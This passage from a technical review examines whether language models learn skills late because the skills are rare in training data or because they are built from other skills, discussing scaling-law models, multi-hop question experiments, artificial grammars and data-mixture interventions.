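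The calculation assumes that all rules are equally common, which is not true of real language, and random rules may be harder or easier to learn than the rules of grammar. As a rough check on real data, Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to a standard set of photographs with ten categories. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol, they estimated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks need. But the range is wide, and nobody knows the true number of levels or rules in a photograph.

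### Skills learned one at a time

In the experiment on three parities, the long parity began to improve just as the network finished learning the two short ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect and found that it can also happen without prerequisites. They trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one a tenth as common as the other. The rare task improved quickly only after the network had learned the common one. It took about twice as long to learn as the common task, but it would take ten times as long under the Quantization Model's rule that learning time is proportional to 1/frequency.

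The explanation is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a task that is a tenth as common moves the parameters a tenth as far. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the update for each parameter. In a simpler version of Adam, every parameter moves by the same fixed amount, and the gradient determines only the direction. While the network still makes large errors on the common task, that task determines nearly all the directions, and the network makes no progress on the rare one. Once those errors are small, the rare task determines the directions, and the network learns it at full speed, however rare it is. Adam's behaviour falls between this simpler rule and plain gradient descent.

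The Domino model is the limiting case of this competition. Each skill is much rarer than the one before, the network learns them strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. After ten times as many steps, the network has ten times as many skills. If the frequency of the n-th skill is proportional to n^−(1+a), as in the Quantization Model, the two models make these predictions:

| | Quantization Model | Domino model |
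|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the n-th skill | proportional to n^(1+a) | proportional to n |
| Exponent of loss in training steps | a/(1+a) | a |
| Exponent of loss in model size | a | a |

If a = 0.4, training for ten times as many steps would cut the loss that scaling can remove to 52% of its value under the Quantization Model and to 40% under the Domino model. Michaud and colleagues' parity networks had an exponent of about 0.45 for steps, closer to the Domino model's 0.4 than to the 0.29 of their own Quantization Model. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several settings of the Adam optimizer, and the best settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

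The Domino model also predicts equal exponents for model size and data, and those in the refitted scaling law are close, at 0.348 and 0.366. This is only modest support, because both models predict that the loss will hardly fall at all for frequencies like those of English words, where a is close to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. Its main assumption, that skills are learned one by one, also fails far down a list of skills that follow a power law, since the 1,000th skill is almost as common as the 999th. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, strict one-by-one learning appeared only for the first few skills and steep frequency distributions.

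The Domino model orders skills by frequency, so the skills it predicts will be learned late are the rare ones. Liu and colleagues had derived it from a less simplified model, in which skills compete for a limited amount of updating. To include prerequisites, they went back to that earlier model and added a factor that holds back a skill until the network has learned the skills it depends on. In one simulation of three skills, each depended on the one before, and the last was the most common. The simulated network still learned them in order of dependence, which was the reverse of their order by frequency.

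### Answering questions with several hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much harder questions become for small language models as depth increases. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and wrote a short profile of each person listing their relations to others. They asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" This question has two hops, because the model has to find Jennifer's instructor and then that person's teacher. The model had to answer immediately, without first writing down the instructor's name.

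Yao and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on all the profiles and some of the questions, and tested it on questions it had not seen. They counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%, and tried training sets of several sizes:

| Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed | Questions needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (smallest set tried) | |
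| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Each extra hop multiplied the data requirement by ten. With half of the two million questions, the four-hop model's accuracy was only 6%. In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, the requirement grew more slowly. Three hops needed five times as much data as two hops, and four hops needed 20 times as much. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which fits the figures, but they cover only three depths and widely spaced training-set sizes.

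Longer questions require more facts and allow many more combinations of relations, with 160,000 at four hops. To separate these two causes, the researchers limited the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a single relation each. The model then learned the task from only 20,000 questions, although it still had to follow four facts in a row. The number of combinations therefore accounted for most of the training data the model had needed. The model did generalise to new questions, but only after seeing about an eighth of all possible ones.

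To see how the trained model found its answers, the researchers also replaced the internal numbers at one layer with those from another question and measured the effect on the answer. Information about the first person in the chain mattered mostly in the first layer, information about the second in the second and third layers, and information about later people in higher layers. A model that works this way needs more layers for more hops, and Yao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops. This may also partly explain how much training data the model needs. Each layer runs only once per answer, so the model can't use a fact for a later hop if it has learned to look up that fact only in an early layer.

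A curriculum cut the number of four-hop questions the model needed from two million to 100,000, not counting the shorter questions. The model trained first on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions, and finally on all three lengths. The internal look-up for the first hop appeared in the first stage, and the later stages added to it. The data requirement still rose with each hop.

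Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only a little, even though the number of training steps was the same. This is hard to explain with the staircase theory, in which the network finds the right order without help as long as the intermediate terms are included. One possible reason is that in a staircase, the answer to every example includes both the parts and the whole, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with three parities. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, short and long questions were separate examples, so the model could learn to answer the short ones without building anything it could use for the long ones.

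Developers normally shuffle the text they train language models on, which resembles the mixed version more than the curriculum. But the experiment used invented facts and small models. Yao and colleagues found similar data requirements in versions of GPT-2 with up to 770 million parameters and in a model already pretrained on text, but they tested nothing larger.

### Writing out the steps

A model that is allowed to write out intermediate steps before it answers can learn from far fewer examples. Asked for the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer, it can first write that Jennifer's instructor is Robert and then look up Robert's teacher, so each step is a one-hop question. The model needs to learn only the facts and how to work through them in order, without seeing examples of every kind of combination. The 500 profiles contain at most 10,000 facts, compared with 16 million possible four-hop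 questions.

Chain of thought also removes the limit that a fixed number of layers sets on an immediate answer. Each token the model writes becomes input, so the model runs through all its layers again and can use the earlier result. A calculation with a hundred steps then needs more text but no extra layers.

Written steps also change what the model learns during training. If the training text contains worked solutions, the model has to predict the intermediate results, and getting them right lowers the loss immediately. This has the same effect as adding the terms z1, z1z2 and z1z2z3 to the target in a staircase. Text with only questions and final answers provides no such help. In a sparse parity problem, for example, writing out steps is of little use to a model that does not know which bits to multiply.

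With chain of thought, a model no longer has to learn a stack of prerequisites, but its errors multiply across the written steps. It can reduce this problem gradually by becoming more reliable. Yao and colleagues point out that chain of thought also makes answers slower and that worked examples are expensive to produce. They did not repeat their own experiment with written steps, so there is no direct comparison of how much data each approach needs on the same questions.

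### Features that form before the loss falls

A model may be learning the parts of a deep skill while its loss hardly changes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in small transformers trained on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and searching a network of connected points. For each amount of compute, they tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate and kept the best result. On six of the ten tasks, the loss stayed almost flat or fell slowly over a wide range of compute, then fell steeply.

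To see what a model had learned during the slow phase, Naidu and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from the model's internal numbers. For addition, one quantity is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when two 1s are added. Before the loss fell, the probes could read the carries at the early positions of the sum, and did so better than probes on an untrained model. The same was true of several quantities in the other tasks, such as the list of points still to visit in a search. The researchers call these early-learned quantities quiet features.

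They then removed the direction in the model's activations that encoded a feature and measured the loss again. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than one billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. In the search task, removing the list of points raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. Removing one of the input bits that the probes had found made no difference in 16-bit addition, though it did in longer sums.

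These removals used models that had already solved the task or come close to it. They show that the finished model relies on the carry, but not that learning the carry early caused the later drop in loss. The order in which the features appeared also fits a stack of prerequisites only loosely, since some features appeared at about the same time as others that should depend on them. Many quiet features became harder to read again after the loss had fallen, perhaps because the models with the most compute had learned another way to do the task.

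## When a skill is both rare and composed

Rarity and compositional depth often delay the same skill. A deep skill is usually also rare, because it comes up only where all its parts come up together. The two delays can multiply. But in some experiments, very common skills make rare ones easier to learn when the same examples use both.

### How depth makes a skill rare

Suppose that four skills each occur in one text in a thousand, independently of one another. All four then occur together in one text in a trillion. At 1,000 tokens per text, a training run on ten trillion tokens covers ten billion texts. Each skill occurs in about ten million of them, but the chance that even one text uses all four is about 1%.

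The four-part skill is too rare for a model to learn if it needs examples of the full combination, but if it can work out the combination from the parts, what matters is how often each part appears, which is one in a thousand. Depth therefore makes a skill effectively rarer only to the extent that the model fails to generalise.

Assuming that skills occur independently exaggerates how rarely they occur together. If four skills belong to one specialised subject that makes up 1% of texts, and each occurs independently in a tenth of those texts, then each occurs in one text in a thousand overall. All four occur together in one text in a million, which is a million times more often than if they were independent across all texts.

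Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated how much a learner gains by using the parts. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, with a learner that has to predict the last token of each string. One way is to count which token follows each possible context, which requires seeing every possible string. The other is to learn which groups of tokens are interchangeable and replace each group with the hidden symbol it stands for. With 32 symbols, eight rules per symbol and two symbols per group, the two ways need roughly these numbers of examples (ignoring constant factors):

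| Levels | Length of string | Counting whole strings | Using the hidden parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 8 | 67 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 16 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 67 million |

Using the parts gives no advantage for short strings. At four levels, a learner that counts strings needs about 17 million times as many examples as one that uses the parts. Even for the learner that uses the parts, the data requirement grows 64-fold with each level. Real networks may fall between the two, as Yao and colleagues' model did on four-hop questions.

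Depth might even cause the power law that the rarity explanation assumes. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens and found a long tail of tokens that models learn late. They suggest that the layered structure of language causes this tail, but their measurements show only that it exists.

### Rare rules in a deep hierarchy

In the original Random Hierarchy Model, all rules are equally common, so only depth can delay learning. In their 2025 work on learning curves, Cagnetta and colleagues varied how common the rules are at one level, giving the k-th most common rule for each symbol a frequency f_k proportional to k^−(1+a), as in Hutter's model. The rules at all other levels remain equally common.

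They first considered classification, in which the network sees a string and has to name the label at the top of the hierarchy. As in the uniform version, the network learns what a pair of tokens stands for once it can tell how much more often the pair appears with some labels than with others. Suppose there are v symbols, m rules per symbol and L levels, and the k-th rule produces the pair. If that rule is rare, the pair is rarer by the same factor under every label, so the relative difference between labels is still 1/√(m^(L−1)/v). But only about P × f_k/v² of the P training examples have a given label and the given pair, so the relative sampling noise rises to 1/√(P × f_k/v²).

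The noise falls to the size of the difference when P × f_k/v² = m^(L−1)/v, which gives a data requirement of

P = v × m^(L−1)/f_k

If all rules are equally common, f_k is 1/m and the requirement is v × m^L, as before. Otherwise depth and rarity multiply. With v = m = 25, adding a level costs as much as making the rule 25 times rarer. For a = 1, the formula gives:

| Levels | Most common rule (62% of uses) | 5th rule (2.5%) | 25th rule (0.1%) |
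|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 627,000 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 627,000 | 15.7 million |
| 4 | 627,000 | 15.7 million | 392 million |

The network needs 627,000 examples to learn any one of three rules: a very common rule under four levels, a fairly rare rule under three, or a very rare rule under two. The data requirement alone is therefore not enough to tell which of these rules the network has learned.

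There is also no sensible way to divide the delay between the two causes. The rarest rule under four levels takes 392 million examples to learn. Making it 25 times more common would cut that by 376 million, and so would removing one level. Either change alone removes 96% of the delay, so each cause seems to account for nearly all of it.

The network classifies a string correctly only if it has learned the rules behind every pair in it. If it has learned only the five most common rules, which make up 91% of uses, it correctly classifies 83% of strings with two pairs, 69% with four and 48% with eight. The chain formula applies here too, with unlearned rules in place of unreliable steps. In this task, depth delays the learning of each rule and increases the errors caused by any rule the network hasn't learned.

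Once the amount of data is well above v × m^(L−1), the error is roughly proportional to

2^(L−1) × (P/(v × m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a))

The exponent, a/(1+a), is the same as in Hutter's model and depends only on how uneven the frequencies are. If a = 1, ten times more data cuts the error to about a third, whatever the depth. Depth determines how long the plateau lasts before this decline begins. For v = m = 25, it lasts for about 625 examples with two levels, 16,000 with three and 390,000 with four. The network can't be memorising whole strings, because nearly every string it sees is new, but someone who measured only the slope of the curve would conclude that it was memorising a list of items.

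Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory on deep convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer. With two levels and v = m = 25, the measured error closely followed the prediction for several values of a. When they varied the number of symbols and rules, the curves coincided once they divided the amount of data by v × m^(L−1). Making the rules uneven at a different level changed little. They found the same pattern with three levels and smaller sets of symbols, but they didn't test more than three levels, so the table's four-level results are extrapolations.

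### Predicting the next token

Language models usually predict the next token rather than a label for a whole string. When Cagnetta and colleagues used the same artificial language for next-token prediction, depth set the exponent of the learning curve and frequency affected only its details, the reverse of their roles in label prediction.

The network can lower its loss one level at a time, and each additional level takes about m² times as much data to learn. Each level learned also rules out some candidates for the last token. If there are v possible symbols, each with m rules that produce s symbols, the rules allow m × v of the v^s possible groups, or a share of m/v^(s−1).

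With s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, the rules allow 256 of 1,024 pairs, or a quarter. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, the average number of tokens that could still come last is about 9.3 after the network has learned one level, 3.3 after two, 1.8 after three and 1.5 after four. It approaches 1.33 rather than 1 because some strings have more than one valid ending. The excess over 1.33 falls to a quarter with each level, and once it is small, the excess loss falls at the same rate.

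The exponent then follows in three steps:

- The data needed to learn ℓ levels is proportional to m^(2ℓ), so the number of levels learned is about log P/(2 log m).
- The excess loss after ℓ levels is proportional to (m/v^(s−1))^ℓ.
- Putting the number of levels into the loss gives an excess loss proportional to P^(log(m/v^(s−1))/(2 log m)).

In the example, one more level takes 64 times as much data and cuts the excess loss to a quarter, so the exponent is log(1/4)/(2 log 8) = −1/3. Ten times as much data cuts the excess loss to 46% of its previous value.

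Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has an extra minus sign before the logarithm. Since m/v^(s−1) is less than 1, its logarithm is already negative, so the printed formula would make the loss rise as the data grows. This must be a misprint, because their graphs show the loss falling. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that the logarithm is negative, but their definition of the exponent contains the same mistake.

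Uneven rule frequencies do not change either of the two quantities that determine the exponent. At every level, the data a rule needs is proportional to 1/f_k, so the network learns each level gradually instead of in one step. With eight rules and a = 1, the rarest rule needs 64 times as much data as the most common one, which happens to be the same factor that one more level adds. The gap between rules stays at 64 however many levels there are, whereas the data needed for depth multiplies with every level. Depth therefore determines the slope over a long enough range of data.

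To check this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on strings with four levels, using the values of s, v and m above. They varied how often each rule was used, from all rules being equally common to each symbol using only one rule. The curves differed in shape and in the loss they approached, but all fell at about the predicted rate.

These results depend on the number of rules being small. A language has many more than eight ways to express most ideas, and its rare words and facts form a very long tail. If the tail is long enough, a model may never learn all of it from any realistic amount of data, and the frequencies could keep affecting the slope. In the classification task with 25 rules and a = 1, the power law that comes from frequency covers only a 625-fold range of data, after which the network has learned all the rules.

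The model in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) combines the two causes differently. Depth lets the network find a useful intermediate representation, whose components vary in strength according to a power law. The network recovers each component abruptly, but each at a different amount of data, so the total error falls smoothly. The proof assumes that the hierarchy is fixed in advance, the inputs are normally distributed and the network is trained one layer at a time.

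There is some evidence that the account of next-token prediction applies to real text. Cagnetta and Wyart found that the relation between characters in Shakespeare's plays weakens with the distance d between them, roughly as d^(−1.4). A data set of P examples can only reveal relations stronger than about 1/√P, so the distance over which a model can learn to use context should grow as P^(1/2.8). Using context from twice as far away would take about seven times as much text.

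They then trained small transformers with context windows of different lengths on Shakespeare. The amount of data at which the loss stopped falling grew with the length of the window, as predicted. They found the same with Wikipedia articles. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) goes further and predicts the exponent for data from measured properties of text, without an artificial grammar or fitted constants. The prediction matches experiments best with long context windows.

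Distance is only a rough measure of depth, however. When a name reappears after 500 tokens, the model only has to copy it. The experiments on real text support the claim that models learn to use distant context late, but not that depth is the reason.

### How common skills help with rare ones

In both of Cagnetta and colleagues' tasks, rarity only makes deep skills harder to learn. But Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Power of Power Law* that training on an even mix of skills can make composed tasks much harder to learn, even though the model sees the rare skills more often.

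The proof covers a simple task with d skills, each with a hidden value of +1 or −1. An example lists k randomly chosen skills and gives the product of their hidden values. The model has to work out every skill's value from many such examples. When k = 2, an example that lists skills 7 and 12 with the product −1 shows that their values differ, but not which one is negative.

If all skills are equally common, a gradient-trained model needs at least about d^(k/2) examples. If the frequency of the j-th most common skill is proportional to j^−α, about d^(2α) examples are enough. (The exponent α corresponds to 1 + a in the earlier models.) With d = 100 skills and α = 1.5, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, about a million examples are enough under the power law. If the skills are equally common, the model needs at least 10,000 examples for products of k = 4 skills, a million for six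 and 100 million for eight. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage for the power law only when k is larger than about 4α.

The advantage comes from the way the skills in an example depend on one another. An example teaches the model the value of one skill only if the model already has some idea of the others. During training, the signal for skill j is proportional to

f_j × A^(k−1)

Here f_j is the frequency of skill j, and A measures how well the model's current estimates agree with the true values, averaged over the skills in proportion to their frequency. The estimates start out random. With an even mix of 100 skills, the random errors nearly cancel out, and A is about 0.1 times the typical size of the estimates. With α = 1.5, a few skills dominate the average, so A is about 0.45 times that size. For k = 4, this makes A^(k−1) about 94 times larger than in the even mix. So although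 the rarest skill is 24 times less common than in the even mix, even its signal is about four times stronger.

The signal for the rare skills then grows as the model learns the common ones. The ten most common skills make up 83% of all draws, so in an example with one rare skill, the other three are all among those ten 57% of the time. Once the model knows the ten, every such example reveals the value of the rare skill. With an even mix, the model has no common skills to learn first, so it has to learn all the skills at once from a very weak signal.

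This is similar to the staircase functions, in which a simple term makes the next one easier to find. Those functions include the simpler terms in the answer, but here every answer is a complete product, and the order in which the model can learn the parts comes only from the uneven frequencies.

The theorem has several restrictions:

- The exponent α must be greater than 1, and k must be even and must not grow with the number of skills.
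- The learner has the same form as the target, so it already knows that the answer is a product of k hidden numbers and only has to find the numbers.
- The lower limit for an even mix applies to methods that learn from averages of the answer multiplied by some function of the input, as gradient training on fresh examples with a squared error does. A program that treated the examples as simultaneous equations could find the values from little more than d examples.

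### Experiments with uneven training data

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on less artificial tasks. In one, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to answer expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 without writing out any steps. Each expression had four operations on numbers from 1 to 50. In one set of runs, all numbers were equally common in the training data. In the other, their frequencies followed a power law with α = 1, with the numbers ranked in random order. The researchers tested both versions on expressions in which all numbers were equally common. After 10,000 training steps, the model trained on the power law was right about 82% of the time, compared with about 64% for the model whose training data had the same number frequencies as the test.

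The other main experiment used the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The model had to give the result of applying four of them in a row. A small four-layer transformer failed to learn this when all the rearrangements were equally common in training, but learned it almost perfectly when their frequencies followed a power law with α = 1.5. It learned combinations of common rearrangements first and the rare ones later. During training, examples with one rare rearrangement produced larger gradients when the other three were common, as the explanation requires.

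Training failed or stalled early when the data was less uneven (α = 0.5 or 0.75). With more uneven data (α = 1.5), it progressed fastest at first but ended behind α = 1 and α = 1.25 because the rarest rearrangements appeared so seldom. A developer might therefore do best to start with uneven data and make it more even later, though the researchers did not try this. Wang, Yang and colleagues did adjust the mix during training. They gave more weight to text containing many tokens that a model with 290 million parameters was about to learn, and its loss fell 11% faster.

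Some of the advantage might come from making easy skills the most common. The standard order, for example, starts with an easy rearrangement, leaving all five objects in place. With α = 1, the model learned the task when the frequency of rearrangements followed the standard order, but not when it followed a random order. With α = 1.5, it learned with either order, and also with the standard order reversed, so unevenness helps even when the easy rearrangements aren't the most common. This suggests that the effect could be larger in natural text, where common skills are probably also easier.

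Uneven data also sped up learning of multi-hop questions and of artificial school maths problems with two to eight operations. The multi-hop questions were like Yao and colleagues', with 20 or 50 people and three or four hops, and the researchers made some relations, such as "teacher", more common than others. For the rearrangement task, they also tried a curriculum that started with one rearrangement and built up to four. With an even mix, the model learned under this curriculum, but its progress stalled several times. Using the power law instead removed most of these stalls.

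The experiments support the mechanism more than the formula. The theorem requires α above 1, but the arithmetic experiment used exactly 1. For α = 1.5, the theorem guarantees an advantage only for products of more than six skills, but the rearrangement task had four. Combining rearrangements is also harder than multiplying signs, because the order matters. The theorem shows that common skills can help learning get started, but it doesn't predict how much they help in any of these tasks.

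### When common skills help and when they hurt

These results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that common tasks overwrite what a small network has learned about rare ones. The results probably differ because the skills are related differently. In Huang and colleagues' regression setting, each example belonged to one task, so an example of a common task taught the network nothing about a rare one and could only interfere with learning it. In the rearrangement task, a rare skill appears in the same examples as common ones, and the model can't learn the rare skill from those examples until it knows the common ones.

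Making a rare fact, such as a botanist's birthplace, more common in the training data should help a model learn it, and the common facts it displaces would not have made it easier to learn. A rare method in mathematics is different because its examples also use arithmetic and algebra. Cutting back on ordinary arithmetic to make room for more examples of the method could therefore delay it. When a model learns a skill depends on how often the skills that appear alongside it occur in the training data, as well as how often the skill itself does.

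Cagnetta and colleagues' classification task does not fit this division neatly. A network that knows the common rules can read most of a string, and the label should then help it work out what the one unfamiliar pair stands for. Rare rules would therefore take less data to learn than the formula predicts. But the theory leaves out this help, and the measured errors matched its predictions. Either the networks could not use the label this way, or doing so made too little difference to see in hierarchies of two or three levels.

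### What the artificial tasks leave out

All of these models give their data a much tidier structure than language has. Cagnetta and colleagues use a tree with a fixed shape, in which each group of symbols has only one meaning, whatever surrounds it. In English, "bank" has several meanings, and a reader needs the rest of the sentence to choose between them. Cagnetta and colleagues also make frequencies uneven at only one level of the tree. They expect the same exponents if every level is uneven, but did not test this.

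Wang and colleagues choose each skill in an example independently, but in real text a rare skill often appears mostly with other rare skills from the same subject. A model would then get little help from common skills, because an example with three unfamiliar parts is nearly as uninformative as one from the even mix.

The theories also explain little about the effect of model size. Cagnetta and colleagues used networks large enough that making them larger did not change the results, and Wang and colleagues' learner has one parameter per skill. Their formulas give the number of examples a network needs when it has enough capacity to learn every skill. A smaller network might also lose what it learns about a rare rule before the next example arrives, and neither formula accounts for this.

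## Experiments that try to separate the two explanations

Compositionally deep skills are usually also rare in training data, so researchers can't tell which property delayed a skill by watching a model learn. They have to vary one property while holding the other fixed. This is hard with natural problems, because more complex solutions are usually also longer. Park and colleagues give this as a reason for studying composition in a number game, and most of the experiments that come close to separating the two properties also use artificial tasks.

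### The logic of the test

Long division, for example, uses subtraction. A researcher could add long-division problems to the training data without adding any subtraction, or the reverse. The long-division problems would show only the answers, because a worked solution contains many subtractions.

Suppose a model learns subtraction by step 10,000 and long division 5,000 steps later. (All these numbers are invented.) If rarity alone sets the timing, as in the Quantization Model, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency and subtraction makes no difference. If subtraction is a prerequisite, the model cannot start on long division until it can subtract, so extra long-division problems shorten only the last 5,000 steps. The model would then learn long division at these steps:

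| Change to the training data | Rarity alone | Subtraction is a prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Ten times as much long division | 1,500 | 10,500 |
| Ten times as much subtraction | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Ten times as much of both | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The two explanations lead to different predictions only when the researcher adds one kind of problem to the training data without the other. An experiment that enriches the whole mix of data adds both kinds, so it can't show which explanation is right.

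The third row is harder to interpret because errors compound across steps. Extra subtraction practice makes each step of a long division more reliable, which would also make the skill appear earlier. An experiment that adds practice on the parts can therefore provide evidence against rarity without showing which mechanism of composition is responsible.

Adding subtraction problems to see whether a model learns long division sooner has two practical difficulties. A training run has a fixed length, so the extra problems must replace something else. If they replace long-division problems, long division becomes rarer, and learning it sooner is then stronger evidence that it depends on subtraction. Extra subtraction practice can also help for reasons other than a dependency, such as the two kinds of problem having the same layout.

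### The order in which open models learn skills

The broadest evidence from real language models is observational and concerns the order in which the models learn skills. Liu and colleagues used 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or translating it, and 38 composite tasks whose intended parts they knew.

For each model, they ranked the tasks by the snapshot at which accuracy passed 80%, and then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. They were high even between models with different training data. Amber trained on mostly natural language and Crystal on a mixture that leaned towards code, and their orders correlated at 0.87. (The study's text counts nine models, but these correlations cover ten, including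 a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Ten models make the 45 pairs that the study reports, while nine would make 36.)

The agreement is weaker with a relative threshold, which counts a task as learned when a model reaches a given fraction of its own best accuracy. The mean correlation falls to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it is below 0.1. Liu and colleagues object that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best accuracy is 10% reaches 80% of its best at 8% accuracy.

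The objection is fair, but fixed thresholds are also biased. A hard task reaches a fixed threshold later than an easy one even if both start to improve at the same time. The researchers also tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, which raises the correlation between models that failed at the same tasks. The figure of 0.81 therefore partly reflects the same tasks being hard for different models.

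The composite skill appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. The study does not define a case. Because 76 is twice 38, the total suggests one case for each of a composite's two parts, but a case can show a composite appearing before both parts only if it covers both. The method section describes a count over every combination of composite, part and model, which would give several hundred cases.

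The result is therefore best read as a share of roughly 70%. If a composite and its two parts came in random order, the composite would be last in only a third of cases, so the tendency looks real. It looks somewhat stronger than it is, though, because a composite also counts as in order if it passes the threshold at the same snapshot as its parts or if the model never learns it. Twelve of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards, and the models mostly failed at these throughout training.

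The exceptions may reflect the choice of tasks more than how models learn. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. In the simple version of this task, the model gets a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", while most of the composites start from a single word, which may be easier. Some composites also have shortcuts. In one, the model must give the first letter of a word's Spanish translation, and the study's example is "hello", where the answer is "h" in both languages, so a model could get it right without knowing any Spanish.

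### Why the order fits both explanations

Even if the models had learned every composite after its parts, this would not have favored the prerequisite explanation over the rarity explanation. Both predict that order, since a composite can't be more frequent than the parts it contains. Liu and colleagues did not measure how frequent any of their tasks were, so they could not check whether the models learned a composite later than its frequency would suggest.

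Compounding errors would also make a composite skill appear after its parts, even if the model could combine them perfectly from the start and the composite were as common in the training data as its parts. If a model gets each of two parts right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets the composite right 64% of the time. It reaches 80% on the composite only when its accuracy on each part is about 89%.

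Amber and Crystal learned the tasks in much the same order, although they were trained on different mixtures of text. If rarity explains the order, changing the mixture should change it. This evidence against rarity is not decisive either, because the two mixtures could still have similar relative frequencies for skills such as forming plurals and translating common words.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of each composite from other tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity on examples it got right, and they assumed that tasks with similar activity have similar learning curves. The predicted accuracy was off by an average of about 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they used all the other tasks, and by 0.24 when they used only the simple ones. So composites resemble one another in ways that the simple tasks do not capture. This fits the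 finding from reinforcement learning that combining skills is partly a skill in itself, but composites might also resemble one another because they are all rare.

### Training on the parts as well as the whole

Intervening on training can help separate the two explanations when the order in which a model learns skills cannot. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether a model trained from scratch can learn one narrow skill from data on that skill alone or needs broader data. They extended the odd-or-even task from the Quantization Model so that some skills depend on others.

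Each example contains 64 random bits and four switches, each tied to its own group of four bits. If only one switch is on, the answer is whether its group has an odd or even number of ones. If all four are on, the answer is whether the 16 bits in the four groups have an odd or even number of ones in total. The 16-bit task is very hard to learn directly, because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four.

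The researchers trained 40 networks, with different random starting parameters, on an equal mix of the four short tasks and the long one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the long task, usually within the first 200 million. The researchers also trained another 40 networks on the long task alone, with the same number of long-task examples at each step as in the mix. None learned it within two billion examples, which is five times as many long-task examples as two billion examples of the mix contain.

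This comes close to separating the two explanations, because adding the parts to the training data led to the skill being learned earlier, even though the share of data for the skill itself fell from 100% to 20%. It also repeats, with many more runs, the earlier experiment with three parities, in which a network learned a long parity soon after learning its two short halves.

Presumably the first hidden layer learns the four short parities and the second combines them, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result, because 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the long task from the mix, though more slowly. Michaud and colleagues note that even these networks learned faster than ones trained on the long task alone, so the broad data must also help in some other way. Perhaps the short tasks reveal which 16 of the 64 bits matter. The researchers call the task "fairly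 contrived" and point out that developers can train many narrow systems on narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

An earlier study, *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), used language models and less extreme tasks. It counted one skill as helping another if a model that split its training equally between the two needed no more data in total to learn the second skill than a model trained on the second skill alone. This is a demanding definition, since half the data goes to the first skill.

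In one of their tasks, a logic puzzle, the model reads statements such as "r = 1", "y = not r" and "b = not y" in random order and gives the value of one variable. To find b, it must first work out r and y. The researchers used a 125-million-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text. When it trained on an equal mix of questions about the first, second and third variables in the chain, it reached the target loss on the third in 35.9% fewer steps than when it trained on the third alone. Only a third of the examples in the mix were about the third variable.

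Another task was adding three-digit numbers, with each digit of the answer treated as a separate skill. A model trained on both the ones and tens digits learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than a model trained only on the ones digit.

If learning time were proportional to 1/frequency, all of these mixtures should have slowed learning:

| Target skill | Target's share of the data in the mix | Expected from frequency alone | Measured |
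|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 16 bits | 20% | 5 times as many examples | 27 of 40 networks learned it, against none without the mix |
| Third variable in a chain | 33% | 3 times as many steps | 36% fewer steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | 50% | 2 times as many steps | 32% fewer steps |

The ones digit result is a reason to read the other rows cautiously. The tens digit isn't needed to work out the ones digit, so the extra practice must have helped in some other way, perhaps by teaching the model to pick out the right digits from the input. The same could be true of part of the gain in the logic puzzle. Chen and colleagues' definition identifies skills that help one another, but one skill can help another without being part of it.

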